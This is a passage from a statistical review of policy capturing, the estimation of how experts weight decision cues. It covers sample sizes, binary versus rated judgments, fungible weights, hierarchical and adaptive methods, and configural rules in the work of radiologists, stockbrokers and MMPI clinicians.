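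The number of cues that count as "used" also depends on the significance level. In a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe haloperidol based on eight symptoms, the average was 2.4 cues at the 0.05 level, 1.9 at 0.01 and 1.0 at 0.001. In another study, 40 physicians and four experts on treatment guidelines made only 20 prescribing decisions each. The guideline experts had an average of 1.25 significant cues, which may reflect the small number of decisions more than how the experts made them.

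The standard for counting a cue as used differs from expert to expert, even with the same cases and significance level, because small weights are easier to detect when the cues explain more of the variance in an expert's judgments. Beckstead compares two people who each judge 160 cases on 19 cues. If the first 18 cues explain 90 per cent of the variance in one person's judgments and 50 per cent in the other's, the last cue must explain about five times as much variance in the second person's judgments to count as used.

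Beckstead's clearest case is the livestock judges who seemed to use far fewer cues with photographs of pigs than with written descriptions. Each judge made 128 judgments from the descriptions and 16 from the photographs. Beckstead measured each cue's effect as the share of variance in the ratings that went with it. The effect was larger with the photographs in 35 of the 77 comparisons (seven judges and eleven cues). One judge had eleven significant cues with the descriptions and none with the photographs, although the median effect was 0.16 with the descriptions and 0.18 with the photographs. Effects estimated from 16 judgments tend to be too large, so these results don't prove that the judges got as much from the photographs, but the drop in significant cues isn't evidence that they got less.

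### Rules of thumb for the number of cases

Cooksey's rule of 5 to 10 cases per cue makes most sense if the aim is to distinguish every weight from zero. If an expert's consistency stays the same while the number of cues grows, the average weight has to shrink, and smaller weights take more cases to detect. With either five or ten uncorrelated, equally weighted cues and a consistency of 0.80, each weight is about 2.6 standard errors from zero at five cases per cue and about 4 at ten cases per cue. In real policies the weights are unequal, so the weights of minor cues are fewer standard errors from zero than this.

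The ratio of cases to cues is less useful as a guide to how precise a weight will be. Five cases per cue give a standard error of 0.14 with five cues but 0.10 with ten, because ten cues require 50 cases rather than 25. Beckstead reports that Thomas Stewart recommended at least 50 cases for 4 to 10 uncorrelated cues, and more if the cues are correlated. With 50 cases and a consistency of 0.80, the standard error is 0.09 to 0.10 across that range. Cooksey suggested that the best number of cases may be closer to 80 or 90, which would reduce the standard error for five cues to about 0.07.

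General regression textbooks often recommend 15 cases per predictor, and some recommend 40. Their main concern is whether an equation fitted to one sample will hold up in another. None of these ratios accounts for the expert's consistency or the correlations among the cues, so the formula is a better guide for a researcher who can roughly estimate both.

Most studies fall well short of these numbers. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 30 studies that used answers to written cases to infer how doctors, nurses or medical students weighed information. The typical study had six or seven cues and about 25 cases, and only two had 50 or more. With six uncorrelated cues, 25 cases and a consistency of 0.80, the margin on one person's weight for a cue is ±0.30.

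Many of these studies had dozens or hundreds of participants. Pooling their answers can give precise average weights, but it doesn't make the estimate of any one doctor's policy more precise. Even the averages may be less certain than they look, because 20 of the 30 studies treated all the answers as independent. A doctor who cares a lot about one symptom does so in case after case, so 25 answers from that doctor contain less information about doctors in general than one answer each from 25 doctors.

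Researchers keep the sets short partly because they worry about tiring people. Bachmann and colleagues mention a reanalysis of 21 commercial studies that suggested a maximum of 20 cases, but they add that there is little rigorous evidence on the limit. The limited evidence they cite suggests that longer sets make answers less reliable without biasing the average. If so, extra cases still help, because an answer with twice the usual variance contributes about half as much information as one given before the participant tires. Yang and Thompson are more worried, because bored participants might change how they judge, and extra cases can't correct for that.

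An expert could judge Cooksey's 80 or 90 cases in one long session or two short ones. Stewart found that most people can make 40 to 75 judgments an hour. In a study by Beckstead and Stamp, 15 people took an average of 32 minutes to judge 80 cases with eight cues. In another study, 77 people took an average of an hour and a quarter to judge 100 cases with twelve cues.

### Ratings and yes-or-no decisions

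Everything so far assumes that the expert gives a rating. Many decisions are recorded only as a yes or a no, such as whether a doctor referred a patient or a committee admitted an applicant. To see how much information this loses, suppose the expert gives each case a score equal to the weighted sum of the cues plus some random scatter, and says yes if the score is above a threshold. A rating gives the researcher that score, but a yes shows only that it was above the threshold.

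The loss depends on where the case lies. Let d be the distance between the case's weighted sum and the threshold, in standard deviations of the scatter. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ the probability of a yes. The yes-or-no answer then contains a fraction

φ² / (Φ(1 − Φ))

of the information in a rating. For a case exactly at the threshold, φ is 0.399 and Φ is 0.5, so the fraction is 0.159 / 0.25, or 0.64. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), a physics paper, derives the same figure, which is exactly 2/π, for any normally distributed measurement cut at its centre. One standard deviation from the threshold the fraction is 0.44, and at two it is 0.13. When a case is clear, the researcher can already guess the answer and learns very little from hearing it.

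Choosing each question based on earlier answers can't get below this limit. Kipnis and Duchi (2017), in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, proved that estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one yes-or-no answer per observation takes at least π/2 (about 1.57) times as many observations as estimating it from the full values. They also describe a simple procedure that reaches the limit in large samples. It moves the threshold slightly up or down after each answer, then averages the thresholds. The equivalent in a policy-capturing study would be to choose cases close to the current estimate of the expert's threshold.

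Yes-or-no answers lose more information when the cases are ordinary, because many of them are clear-cut. Suppose the cues are normally distributed, the expert says yes to half the cases, and the scores behind the answers have a consistency of 0.80. A yes-or-no answer then contains, on average, about 41 per cent as much information about the tradeoffs as a rating, so it would take about 120 decisions to learn as much as from 50 ratings.

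But the researcher can't use cases at the threshold to measure the expert's consistency, because the expert says yes to half of them whether the scatter is large or small. More generally, yes-or-no answers determine the weights only relative to the scatter. An admissions officer with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce the same pattern of answers as one with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, twice the scatter and a threshold twice as high. The researcher can still recover the four-to-one tradeoff between the cues, which is the same for both officers.

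Medical researchers seem to underestimate how much larger a sample they need when the outcome is yes-or-no. The blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) presents an analysis of 21,435 randomized trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, but they also had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The two groups of trials studied different questions, which may account for some of the difference, but the pattern is consistent with researchers enlarging their samples too little to compensate. In many of the trials, the researchers had a numerical outcome and needlessly discarded information by converting it to yes or no.

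One argument for yes-or-no questions comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who recommend asking people to choose because rating and ranking are cognitively demanding. Another is that an expert who doesn't normally put numbers on cases may do so erratically. But in the ordinary cases above, ratings keep their advantage until their scatter has about 2.4 times the variance of the scatter behind the yes-or-no decisions. A possible compromise is to allow a third answer, "unsure". For a case at the middle of the scale, this raises the fraction from 64 to 81 per cent if the expert uses it for scores within about 0.6 standard deviations of the threshold.

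For yes-or-no data, researchers usually replace ordinary regression with logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes. The usual rule of thumb is that the rarer answer should occur at least ten times for each cue. With five cues, an expert who says yes to one case in five would have to judge 250 cases. *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007) traces this rule to two simulation studies. In its own larger simulation, fewer than ten per cue gave acceptable results in a range of circumstances, and other features of the data mattered at least as much. The rule is therefore only a rough guide, but the nurses who judged patients on paper and in a simulator saw far fewer cases than it requires. With 20 different patients and five cues, the rarer answer could occur at most ten times, or twice per cue.

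Yang and colleagues dealt with this by dropping one cue and then, for each nurse, giving a weight of zero to the cues that a stepwise procedure left out. This is close to the practice that Beckstead criticizes, and it probably helps explain why breathing rate had twice as much weight in that analysis as in the later one based on correlations.

### Different weights with nearly the same predictions

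The wrong weights can predict almost as well as the right ones, as they did for the admissions officer, so good predictions don't confirm the weights. Waller (2008) showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more predictors, any set of weights other than the best-fitting one belongs to an infinite family of sets that all fit equally well. He called these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable.

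UCLA's statistics help page *How can I generate fungible regression weights* uses reading, mathematics and science scores to predict the writing scores of 200 students. The best weights are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.21, and they explain 46.7 per cent of the variance. Other sets of weights explain half a percentage point less. One is 0.35, 0.26 and 0.17, so reading counts about twice as much as science. Another is 0.15, 0.37 and 0.25, so reading counts less than science. Predictions from any of these sets correlate 0.995 with those from the best weights.

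In the admissions example, suppose the officer's consistency is 0.80, so the true weights explain 64 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The table shows how much two mistaken sets of weights would explain, depending on how closely the cues are correlated.

| Correlation between test and grades | True weights (0.8, 0.2) | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | Reversed weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
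| 0 | 64% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 59% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 63% | 59% |

Mistakes in the weights are easy to see when the cues are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, a model that weights test scores and grades equally loses about one percentage point, which few researchers would notice, but it gets the tradeoff badly wrong. The officer would give up four points in grades for one extra point on the test (in standard units), while the model's weights imply a one-for-one trade.

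A researcher can tell the officer's weights from equal ones only if the margin of error on the difference between the two weights is smaller than the true difference of 0.6. That takes about a dozen ratings if the cues are uncorrelated and about 120 if their correlation is 0.9.

Collecting more decisions narrows the margin of error, but the range of weights that fit nearly as well as the best ones stays the same. In the writing example, the 95% margin on the weight for reading is about ±0.15 with 200 students and would be about ±0.05 with 2,000, but the weight could still vary between 0.15 and 0.35 for a loss of half a percentage point in fit. No captured policy is exactly right. If the model leaves out a cue or treats a curved relationship as a straight line, the best-fitting weights are not the expert's own, which may fit slightly worse. Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the extrema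 of fungible regression weights*, give a method for finding the set of weights that differs most from the best-fitting set at a chosen loss of fit. Small faults in the model matter less if that set implies practically the same tradeoffs. If it reverses the order of the cues, the researcher needs cases in which those cues disagree.

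## Getting more from fewer decisions

If an expert makes 20 decisions based on five uncorrelated cues and one cue's estimated weight is 0.30, its true weight could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.64. When the expert has no time for more cases, the researcher can make the estimates more precise by using other experts' decisions, a better choice of cases, a model of a similar task, or prior knowledge of whether a cue should count for or against. Each of these methods relies on an extra assumption and can make the estimates worse if that assumption is wrong.

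### Borrowing from other experts

Suppose the expert is one of many doctors who have each judged 20 cases. Across the group, the weight of this cue averages 0.15, and the doctors' true weights have a standard deviation of 0.10. An estimate of 0.30 for this doctor looks rather high by comparison. The doctor may give the cue more weight than most colleagues do, but chance variation in the 20 ratings may also have raised the estimate.

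A hierarchical model allows for both possibilities. It treats each doctor's weights as draws from a distribution that describes the whole group, and it estimates the group and the individuals together. For a single weight, the result is an average of the doctor's own estimate and the group mean, in which each counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

- own estimate: 1 / 0.16² = 39
- group mean: 1 / 0.10² = 100
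- combined estimate: (39 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.15) / 139 = 0.19
- standard error: 1 / √139 = 0.08

The 95% range shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.36. To get the same precision from this doctor alone, the researcher would need about 56 decisions instead of 20. The group matters less as the doctor makes more decisions. If the estimate were still 0.30 after 100 decisions, the combined figure would be 0.26.

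The researcher doesn't know in advance how much the true weights vary between doctors and has to work it out from the estimated weights. The estimates vary more than the true weights because each contains sampling error. In this example, their standard deviation would be about 0.19, since the variances add up (0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.19²). Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the estimates leaves the variance of the true weights. With 100 doctors, the researcher could place the true standard deviation between about 0.04 and 0.15. With 30 doctors, anything from zero to about 0.2 would fit the data, so the researcher would hardly know how far to pull each estimate towards the mean.

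Much of the evidence comes from conjoint studies of what buyers want in a product. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, took people's ratings of a full set of product descriptions and randomly deleted some of the ratings. The hierarchical model could still estimate a person's weights when too few ratings remained for ordinary regression. They also showed mathematically that including more people can often make up for shorter questionnaires. That result applies to estimates of how weights differ across the group, and an individual's weights can remain uncertain.

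Borrowing should help most when people are alike, and simulations support this. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004, *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*) simulated buyers with known weights and combined the estimates from each buyer's own answers with the group average. This reduced the error by 14 to 29 per cent when the buyers had similar weights, but by only 2 to 6 per cent when the weights varied widely. These are best-case figures because the simulations used the true group average, which researchers would not know in a real study.

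The gain was moderate with real people. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) asked 2,255 wine enthusiasts to choose between imaginary wines and later to rank six cases of wine. Weights from a hierarchical model predicted the rankings with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for weights based only on each person's own answers. The New Zealand panel showed no gain (0.42 against 0.43). Borrowing from other people's answers probably explains only part of the overall difference, because the hierarchical model also allowed for mistaken answers and the simpler method did not.

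Borrowing from the group makes estimates less accurate for unusual experts. A doctor whose true weight is 0.45 would, after 20 decisions, get a combined estimate of about 0.23 on average. The typical error would be 0.22, compared with 0.16 from the doctor's own decisions alone, yet the reported standard error would be only 0.08. In this example, borrowing improves the estimate for anyone whose weight is within about 0.21 of the group mean, which is 97 per cent of doctors if the weights follow a normal distribution. But a researcher may be most interested in the other 3 per cent. This adjustment would have made the two rheumatologists who disagreed about their shared patients look more alike than they were.

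The group mean could also mislead if some experts rely on a cue and others ignore it, because hardly anyone would have the average weight. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* used simulations to compare the hierarchical model with one that sorts people into a few types, and found that they recovered individual weights equally well. The hierarchical model performed well even when the simulated people came from distinct groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

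### Choosing each case in the light of earlier answers

An ordinary set of cases includes many whose answers the researcher could have predicted. Adaptive questioning avoids these by using each answer to choose the next case. For example, the admissions officer gives test scores a weight of 0.8 and grades a weight of 0.2. If the researcher knows that neither weight is negative and scales them to add up to 1, the only unknown is the test's weight, which is between 0 and 1. The researcher shows the officer two applicants at a time and asks which is better.

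1. Applicant A is one standard deviation ahead on the test, and B is one ahead on grades. The officer prefers A, so the test's weight is above 0.5.
2. The middle of the remaining range is 0.75. An officer with that weight would be indifferent if A were 0.5 ahead on the test and B were 1.5 ahead on grades. The real officer prefers A, so the weight is above 0.75.
3. The middle is now 0.875, which corresponds to A being 0.3 ahead on the test and B being 2.1 ahead on grades. The officer prefers B, so the weight is between 0.75 and 0.875.

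Each answer halves the range, so seven answers without a mistake would narrow it to less than 0.01.

With more cues, the possible sets of weights form a polyhedron, a flat-sided region with one dimension per weight. The 2004 method of Toubia and colleagues finds the region's centre and its longest axis, which is the combination of weights the researcher knows least about. It then picks products so that the buyer's choice cuts the region through the centre, across the longest axis. The researcher discards the part that contradicts the choice and repeats the procedure. Computing the exact longest axis would keep the buyer waiting too long, so the method approximates the region with an ellipsoid.

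In the simulations, each buyer answered 16 questions, choosing one of four products each time. The table shows the typical error in the weights for random and adaptive questions, as a fraction of the average size of a weight.

| Simulated buyers | Own answers only, random | Own answers only, adaptive | Hierarchical model, random | Hierarchical model, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers, varied weights | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
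| Reliable answers, similar weights | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Erratic answers, varied weights | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Erratic answers, similar weights | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Adaptive questions reduced the error by about a third when buyers answered reliably and the researchers used only each buyer's own answers. They reduced it by only 4 to 6 per cent when combined with a hierarchical model, which also uses other buyers' answers, and they did not help when answers were erratic. Adaptive questions are therefore more useful when a researcher has only one expert, who answers consistently, than when the researcher can also use many other experts' answers.

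Erratic answers do so much damage because the method never returns to values it has ruled out. Suppose the admissions officer misreads the first pair and picks B. The researcher concludes that the test's weight is below 0.5 and asks only about values in that range. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate can't rise above 0.5 to reach the true weight of 0.8.

The 2007 version corrects this by treating every answer as probably right. The region that contradicts an answer keeps some probability, which later answers can raise again. In the wine study, each person completed two questionnaires of ten adaptive or non-adaptive questions. In Australia and New Zealand, the corrected method's predictions correlated 0.48 with people's rankings of the six cases, against 0.45 for a fixed questionnaire based on a pilot study. In the United States, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29. The overall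 difference was borderline significant. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* took a different approach to the problem and outperformed existing questionnaires in most comparisons, both in simulations and with 500 participants.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined other ways that adaptive questioning can fail for decisions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated people who answered 5 to 50 comparisons on 3 to 15 features, fitted a weighted sum to the answers, and counted how many of 1,000 further choices it predicted correctly. They compared two adaptive methods with random questions.

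Random errors in the answers did little harm to the better of the two methods. Even with a lot of error, it was ahead of random questions after 20 comparisons, perhaps because it tracked uncertainty instead of ruling weights out permanently. But when the weights themselves fluctuated from one question to the next, its advantage disappeared at almost every level of fluctuation. If someone who judged cases on ten features switched to a different policy after 20 or 30 comparisons, adaptive questions did no better than random ones for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because the earlier answers still affected which questions were chosen.

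Adaptive questioning had little or no advantage when the fitted model was badly wrong. For people who followed if-then rules, the better adaptive method did slightly better than random questions when there were many features, and as well or worse when there were few. When people used features the researcher hadn't recorded, the advantage shrank as the number of missing features grew.

Real people have at least some of these problems. Keswani and colleagues describe a study in which participants made 60 choices between kidney patients on each of ten days. On some repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, and many participants' weights changed noticeably between days. Adaptive questioning selects choices that are hard to predict, so it may well get more inconsistent answers than a random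 set would.

Another drawback is that questions designed to separate one set of weights from another may not reveal that the expert is using an if-then rule. A researcher who uses adaptive questions should therefore reserve some of the session for randomly chosen cases, which can show whether a weighted sum fits at all.

### Letting the expert correct a model from a related task

Sometimes a good model exists for a similar task, but nobody has recorded outcomes for the new one. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, give the example of an ice-cream chain that can predict sales at its New England shops and is about to open its first shop abroad. The New England model needs ten facts about a shop, but only three are available for the new country. In their method, called model-assisted judgmental bootstrapping, an expert picks a New England shop that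 seems comparable, takes the model's prediction for it, and adjusts that for the new location. After enough cases, the researcher fits a new model to the adjusted estimates, using the three facts available abroad.

To test it, they asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities. One city was in the United States, one was elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one was in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. A randomly chosen group first picked one of 18 large American cities and saw its temperature curve. Nobody received feedback. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city, which made 4,320 models. The table gives average errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

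| City to estimate | Error without help | Error with an American city's curve | Total reduction from help plus fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere | 15.9 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Southern Hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 | 3.3 |

For American cities, the whole gain came from seeing another city's curve. For cities in the Southern Hemisphere, seeing that curve reduced the error by 2.0 degrees, and fitting a model to people's own estimates reduced it by another 1.3. So the fitted model helped most where the existing model was least relevant.

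The adjustments were often poor. For American cities, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the curve unchanged. In the Southern Hemisphere, their adjustments made little difference on average, although the tenth of participants who knew most about weather and climate improved greatly on the curve they had chosen. This suggests the expert's corrections are useful when the expert knows how the two tasks differ, and that it may be better to leave out small corrections to an already suitable model.

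Each model in the experiment had only one cue, the month, so the results don't show that 12 decisions are enough to estimate several weights. Temperatures also follow a smooth yearly cycle, so much of the benefit came from removing implausible jumps. Replacing each month's estimate with the average of the estimates for the months on either side worked about as well. The participants were not experts, and Hardy and colleagues call for tests with experts.

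The method suits a researcher who wants to predict the criterion, but it is risky for recovering an expert's weights. Suppose the existing model gives a cue a weight of 0.40, and the expert, working alone, would give it 0.10. If the expert sees the model's prediction and moves only halfway towards their own judgment, the captured weight will be 0.25. Collecting more decisions will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

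### Restricting the sign or order of the weights

A researcher often knows, before collecting any decisions, whether a cue should raise or lower a judgment. For example, a more serious charge should not lower bail, and better grades should not harm an application. The researcher can use this knowledge by allowing only weights with the expected sign. The simplest way is to set any estimate with the wrong sign to zero.

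This helps most with minor cues. If a cue's true weight is zero and its standard error is 0.16, half of its estimates will be negative. Setting those to zero reduces the typical error to 0.11, the same improvement as adding 14 decisions to the original 20. It also biases the estimate slightly upward, to an average of 0.06 instead of zero. For a cue with a true weight of 0.30, the restriction makes little difference, because only about 3 per cent of estimates would be negative.

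Sign restrictions are more useful when cues are correlated. With 20 applicants whose test scores and grades correlate 0.9, the standard error for the admissions officer's weights is about 0.26, and the estimated weight for grades would be negative about one time in five. When it is negative, the estimated weight for the test is usually too high, so restricting the sign of the grades weight also improves the estimate for the test.

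An order restriction specifies which cues matter more than others. Five positive weights that add up to 1 can be ranked in 120 ways, so a correct ranking rules out 119 of them. This narrows the possibilities about as much as seven error-free answers in an adaptive questionnaire where each answer rules out half of what remains. Toubia and colleagues note that order restrictions are easy to add to their method, because the restrictions shrink the region of possible weights before the first question. The ranking could come from the expert, though people's accounts of their own priorities are not always reliable.

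Knowing the sign of each feature's effect can also make it safer to use other people's decisions. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) argued that researchers may be able to pool data across individuals, even completely, if nearly all the features have a known direction, such as a lower price always being better. People then disagree about how much a feature matters but not about whether it is good or bad. Researchers can restrict the model further by fixing the signs and giving every feature the same weight, which requires no decisions from the expert.

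A restriction can hide a real feature of the policy. In the San Diego hearings, prosecutors tended to ask for more bail from defendants with strong local ties, the opposite of the expected direction. A researcher who had ruled out that direction would have reported a weight of zero for local ties. Fitting the model without restrictions as well is a useful check. If an unrestricted weight is more than two standard errors on the wrong side of zero, the researcher should doubt the assumed direction more than the data.

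### Recent attempts to learn one person's preferences

Developers who want to adapt AI systems to individual users also have to learn weights from a few choices. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) combines borrowing with adaptive questions. It represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users, then picks comparisons that help determine the proportions. The user doesn't have to resemble any single earlier user, and the researchers don't need to list the relevant cues in advance.

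Tests with simulated users can show how closely a method recovers the true weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) gave five simulated users known weights on five image qualities, then estimated those weights from a limited number of pairwise choices. It measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions. The best result was 0.99, for a user who cared mainly about two qualities. For users who cared about all five equally or almost equally, the similarity was 0.87.

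A cosine of 0.87 still allows large mistakes about tradeoffs. If the true weights of five qualities are all 0.20, an estimate of 0.43 for one quality and about 0.14 for each of the others scores 0.87, although it makes that quality three times as important as each of the others. The researchers concluded that exact weights are hard to recover from so little feedback, even in a controlled setting.

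With real users, knowing about the individual has so far added little to predictions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models. They measured twelve features of each answer, such as its length and formatting. Each person contributed about 21 ratings, from a median of six conversations, so an ordinary regression for each person would have had only a few more ratings than coefficients to estimate.

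People differed consistently in how much some features mattered to them, especially length, but the data were too sparse to estimate any one person's weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the whole group improved it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up that recruited 530 of the same people two years later, in which training a model on an individual's own choices gave only marginal gains over training it on everyone's.

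The group's weights can predict nearly as well as an individual's own estimated weights even if people's weights differ, because with six conversations per person, the errors in the individual estimates can cancel out most of the benefit of using them. Individual weights should help more when experts disagree as strongly as the two rheumatologists did, because a pooled model has to be wrong about at least one of them.

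## Choosing between a weighted sum and other decision rules

The estimates so far assume that the expert adds up the cues, but an expert may decide in other ways. An admissions officer might reject anyone with poor grades, however high the test score, or look at the interview only when the other scores leave the case open. Suppose the officer has three scores out of 10 for each applicant (test, grades and interview) and could be using any of these rules:

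- Weighted sum: 0.4 × test + 0.4 × grades + 0.2 × interview. The officer admits anyone who reaches 6.5.
- Sum with an interaction: the same sum plus 0.2 × (test − 6) × (grades − 6), with the same pass mark. The value of a test point now depends on the applicant's grades. With grades of 9, an extra point on the test adds 1.0 to the total, and with grades of 4 it adds nothing.
- Cutoff on every cue: the officer admits anyone with at least 5 on all three.
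- Sequence of checks: the officer rejects anyone with grades below 5, then admits anyone left with a test score of at least 9, then admits anyone left with an interview score of at least 7, and rejects the rest.

| Applicant (test, grades, interview) | Weighted sum | Sum with interaction | Cutoff on every cue | Sequence of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 9, 3) | 7.8, admit | 9.6, admit | reject | admit |
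| B (6, 6, 6) | 6.0, reject | 6.0, reject | admit | reject |
| C (10, 4, 7) | 7.0, admit | 5.4, reject | reject | reject |
| D (5, 8, 8) | 6.8, admit | 6.4, reject | admit | admit |
| E (8, 8, 8) | 8.0, admit | 8.8, admit | admit | admit |
| F (4, 4, 4) | 4.0, reject | 4.8, reject | reject | reject |

All four rules admit E, who is strong throughout, and reject F, who is weak throughout, but no two give the same results for A, B, C and D. Under the weighted sum, C's perfect test score makes up for weak grades, so psychologists call this kind of rule compensatory. Nothing can make up for grades of 4 under the cutoff rule or the sequence of checks.

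### Radiologists and stockbrokers

Experts often say they read cues in patterns, so that one cue changes the meaning of another. In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer looked for such patterns in the judgments of radiologists, who used X-ray signs to decide whether stomach ulcers were malignant. They used analysis of variance, which separates the average effect of each sign from the extra effect of particular combinations. Slovic (1968) reports in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* that the radiologists interpreted some signs in light of others, but that this had only a slight influence overall. A weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

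Slovic then applied the method to two young stockbrokers. Each rated 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale from "strong recommendation not to buy" to "strong recommendation to buy". Eleven facts described each company, each with two possible values, such as a high or low dividend yield or a rising or falling profit margin. For Broker A, single facts explained about 72 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and interactions between facts explained another 7 per cent. For Broker B, the figures were 80 and 5 per cent. Slovic describes the radiologists' percentages as comparable.

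The brokers thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings correlated only 0.32. A company's near-term prospects influenced Broker A most, while the yearly trend in its earnings influenced Broker B most. Different weights like these are enough to produce a good deal of disagreement, even without interactions between factors.

Slovic doubted that shares of variance were the right measure, because variance depends on the square of an effect. If an interaction shifts the average rating a third as much as a single fact does, it accounts for only a ninth as much variance. By size of shift, interactions made up 27 per cent of all the effects on Broker A's ratings and 19 per cent of those on Broker B's. Both measures are correct, since the share of variance indicates how much worse a weighted sum would predict the ratings overall, and the shift indicates how wrong it could be about a particular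 company.

Some of the interactions may have been due to chance. Eleven facts form 55 pairs, so two or three pairs would pass a 5 per cent significance test even if neither broker used interactions. Slovic found six significant interactions for one broker and five for the other. But two of them appeared for both brokers in almost identical form, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Broker A could also explain the patterns. If profit margins were falling, a high dividend yield made a stock more attractive because it compensated for poor prospects. If margins were rising, a high yield made the stock less attractive because a growing company would normally reinvest the money. A weighted sum can't express this because it must count a high yield as good in both situations or bad in both.

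### How well a weighted sum imitates other rules

A weighted sum can fit an expert's ratings well even if the expert isn't adding up the cues, which is why Hoffman called such models paramorphic. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer measured how good the fit can be in that case. He programmed a computer to rate applicants by eleven known rules, several of which members of an admissions committee said they used. The applicants covered all 64 combinations of three cues with four levels each. He then fitted a weighted sum to the ratings. The table gives its correlation with the ratings for six of the rules, applied without error.

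| Rule for rating the applicant | Correlation with the fitted weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Count the cues on which the applicant is in the top two levels | 0.89 |
| Multiply two of the cues | 0.88 |
| Favour an outstanding score if there is no very low one, and the reverse | 0.85 |
| Take the cues in order and decide on the first extreme one | 0.82 |
| Use the lowest score | 0.75 |
| Let the first cue determine which of the other two to use | 0.71 |

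The weighted sum does well because raising one score under these rules usually raises the rating or leaves it unchanged, and a sum with positive weights behaves in roughly the same way. But the rules can give the same applicant very different results. Rorer describes an applicant with very high scores on everything except one very low score. The lowest-score rule rejects this applicant, the counting rule admits them, and the rule that looks for outstanding and very low scores puts them in the middle.

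Rorer concluded that researchers could hardly ever detect such rules in practice, but his own figures are less discouraging for the lowest-score rule. When he added enough random error to lower the correlation between repeated ratings to 0.60, the weighted sum correlated 0.58 with a fresh set of ratings, while a model with squares and products of the cues correlated 0.73. That difference is detectable, although he had 64 cases and only three cues. For the rule that multiplied two cues, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.76.

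The approximation fails if one cue reverses the meaning of another, as profit margins did with dividend yield for Broker A. In over ten years of searching, Rorer and his colleagues found good examples of such reversals only among stock market indicators. A milder problem arises when one cue determines whether another is worth using. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* gives an example in which one cue is right 90 per cent of the time when a second cue has one value, but only 50 per cent when it has the other. If the two values are equally common, the main cue is right 70 per cent of the time overall. The second cue predicts nothing by itself, so a weighted sum gives it no weight and relies on the main cue equally in every case.

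### Valid patterns in personality profiles

A model that predicts outcomes should keep an expert's interactions between cues only if they help predict those outcomes. The most thoroughly studied data come from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives a profile of scores on several scales. In the 1950s Paul Meehl had 29 clinicians judge 861 patients' profiles on a scale from least to most psychotic. The criterion was the diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis that each patient's clinic had made. Lewis Goldberg later searched for nonlinear rules that could predict the diagnosis better than a simple sum of five scales, two of them subtracted, and found none. Of 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used, only one correlated significantly with the part of the diagnosis that a linear model left unexplained, and that correlation could be due to chance.

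Yet the unmodelled component in these data was positive. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified part of what the clinicians knew by looking for patterns in their judgments and then testing the same patterns on the diagnoses. The useful pattern was scatter, meaning how widely a patient's scores vary within a group of related scales. For example, two patients may have the same total on two scales associated with psychosis, one with moderate scores on both and the other with one high score and one low score. The second patient is more likely to be psychotic, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis under the diagnostic system of the time.

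Ganzach added two measures of scatter, one for the psychotic scales and one for the neurotic scales, to Goldberg's five-scale sum. When he fitted the models to a separate set of patients and tested them on Meehl's, the correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.46. With the two sets swapped, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. Clinicians who relied more on scatter also had more nonlinear accuracy, which a weighted sum could not explain. Across the 29 clinicians, reliance on the two measures had a multiple correlation of 0.62 with that accuracy.

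Some clinics had seen the MMPI results before making their diagnoses, so scatter might predict how staff interpreted the test rather than the patients' condition. Ganzach therefore looked separately at 300 patients whose clinics had not seen the results. Both scatter measures still predicted part of what the linear model missed, though the correlations were small (0.12 and −0.16).

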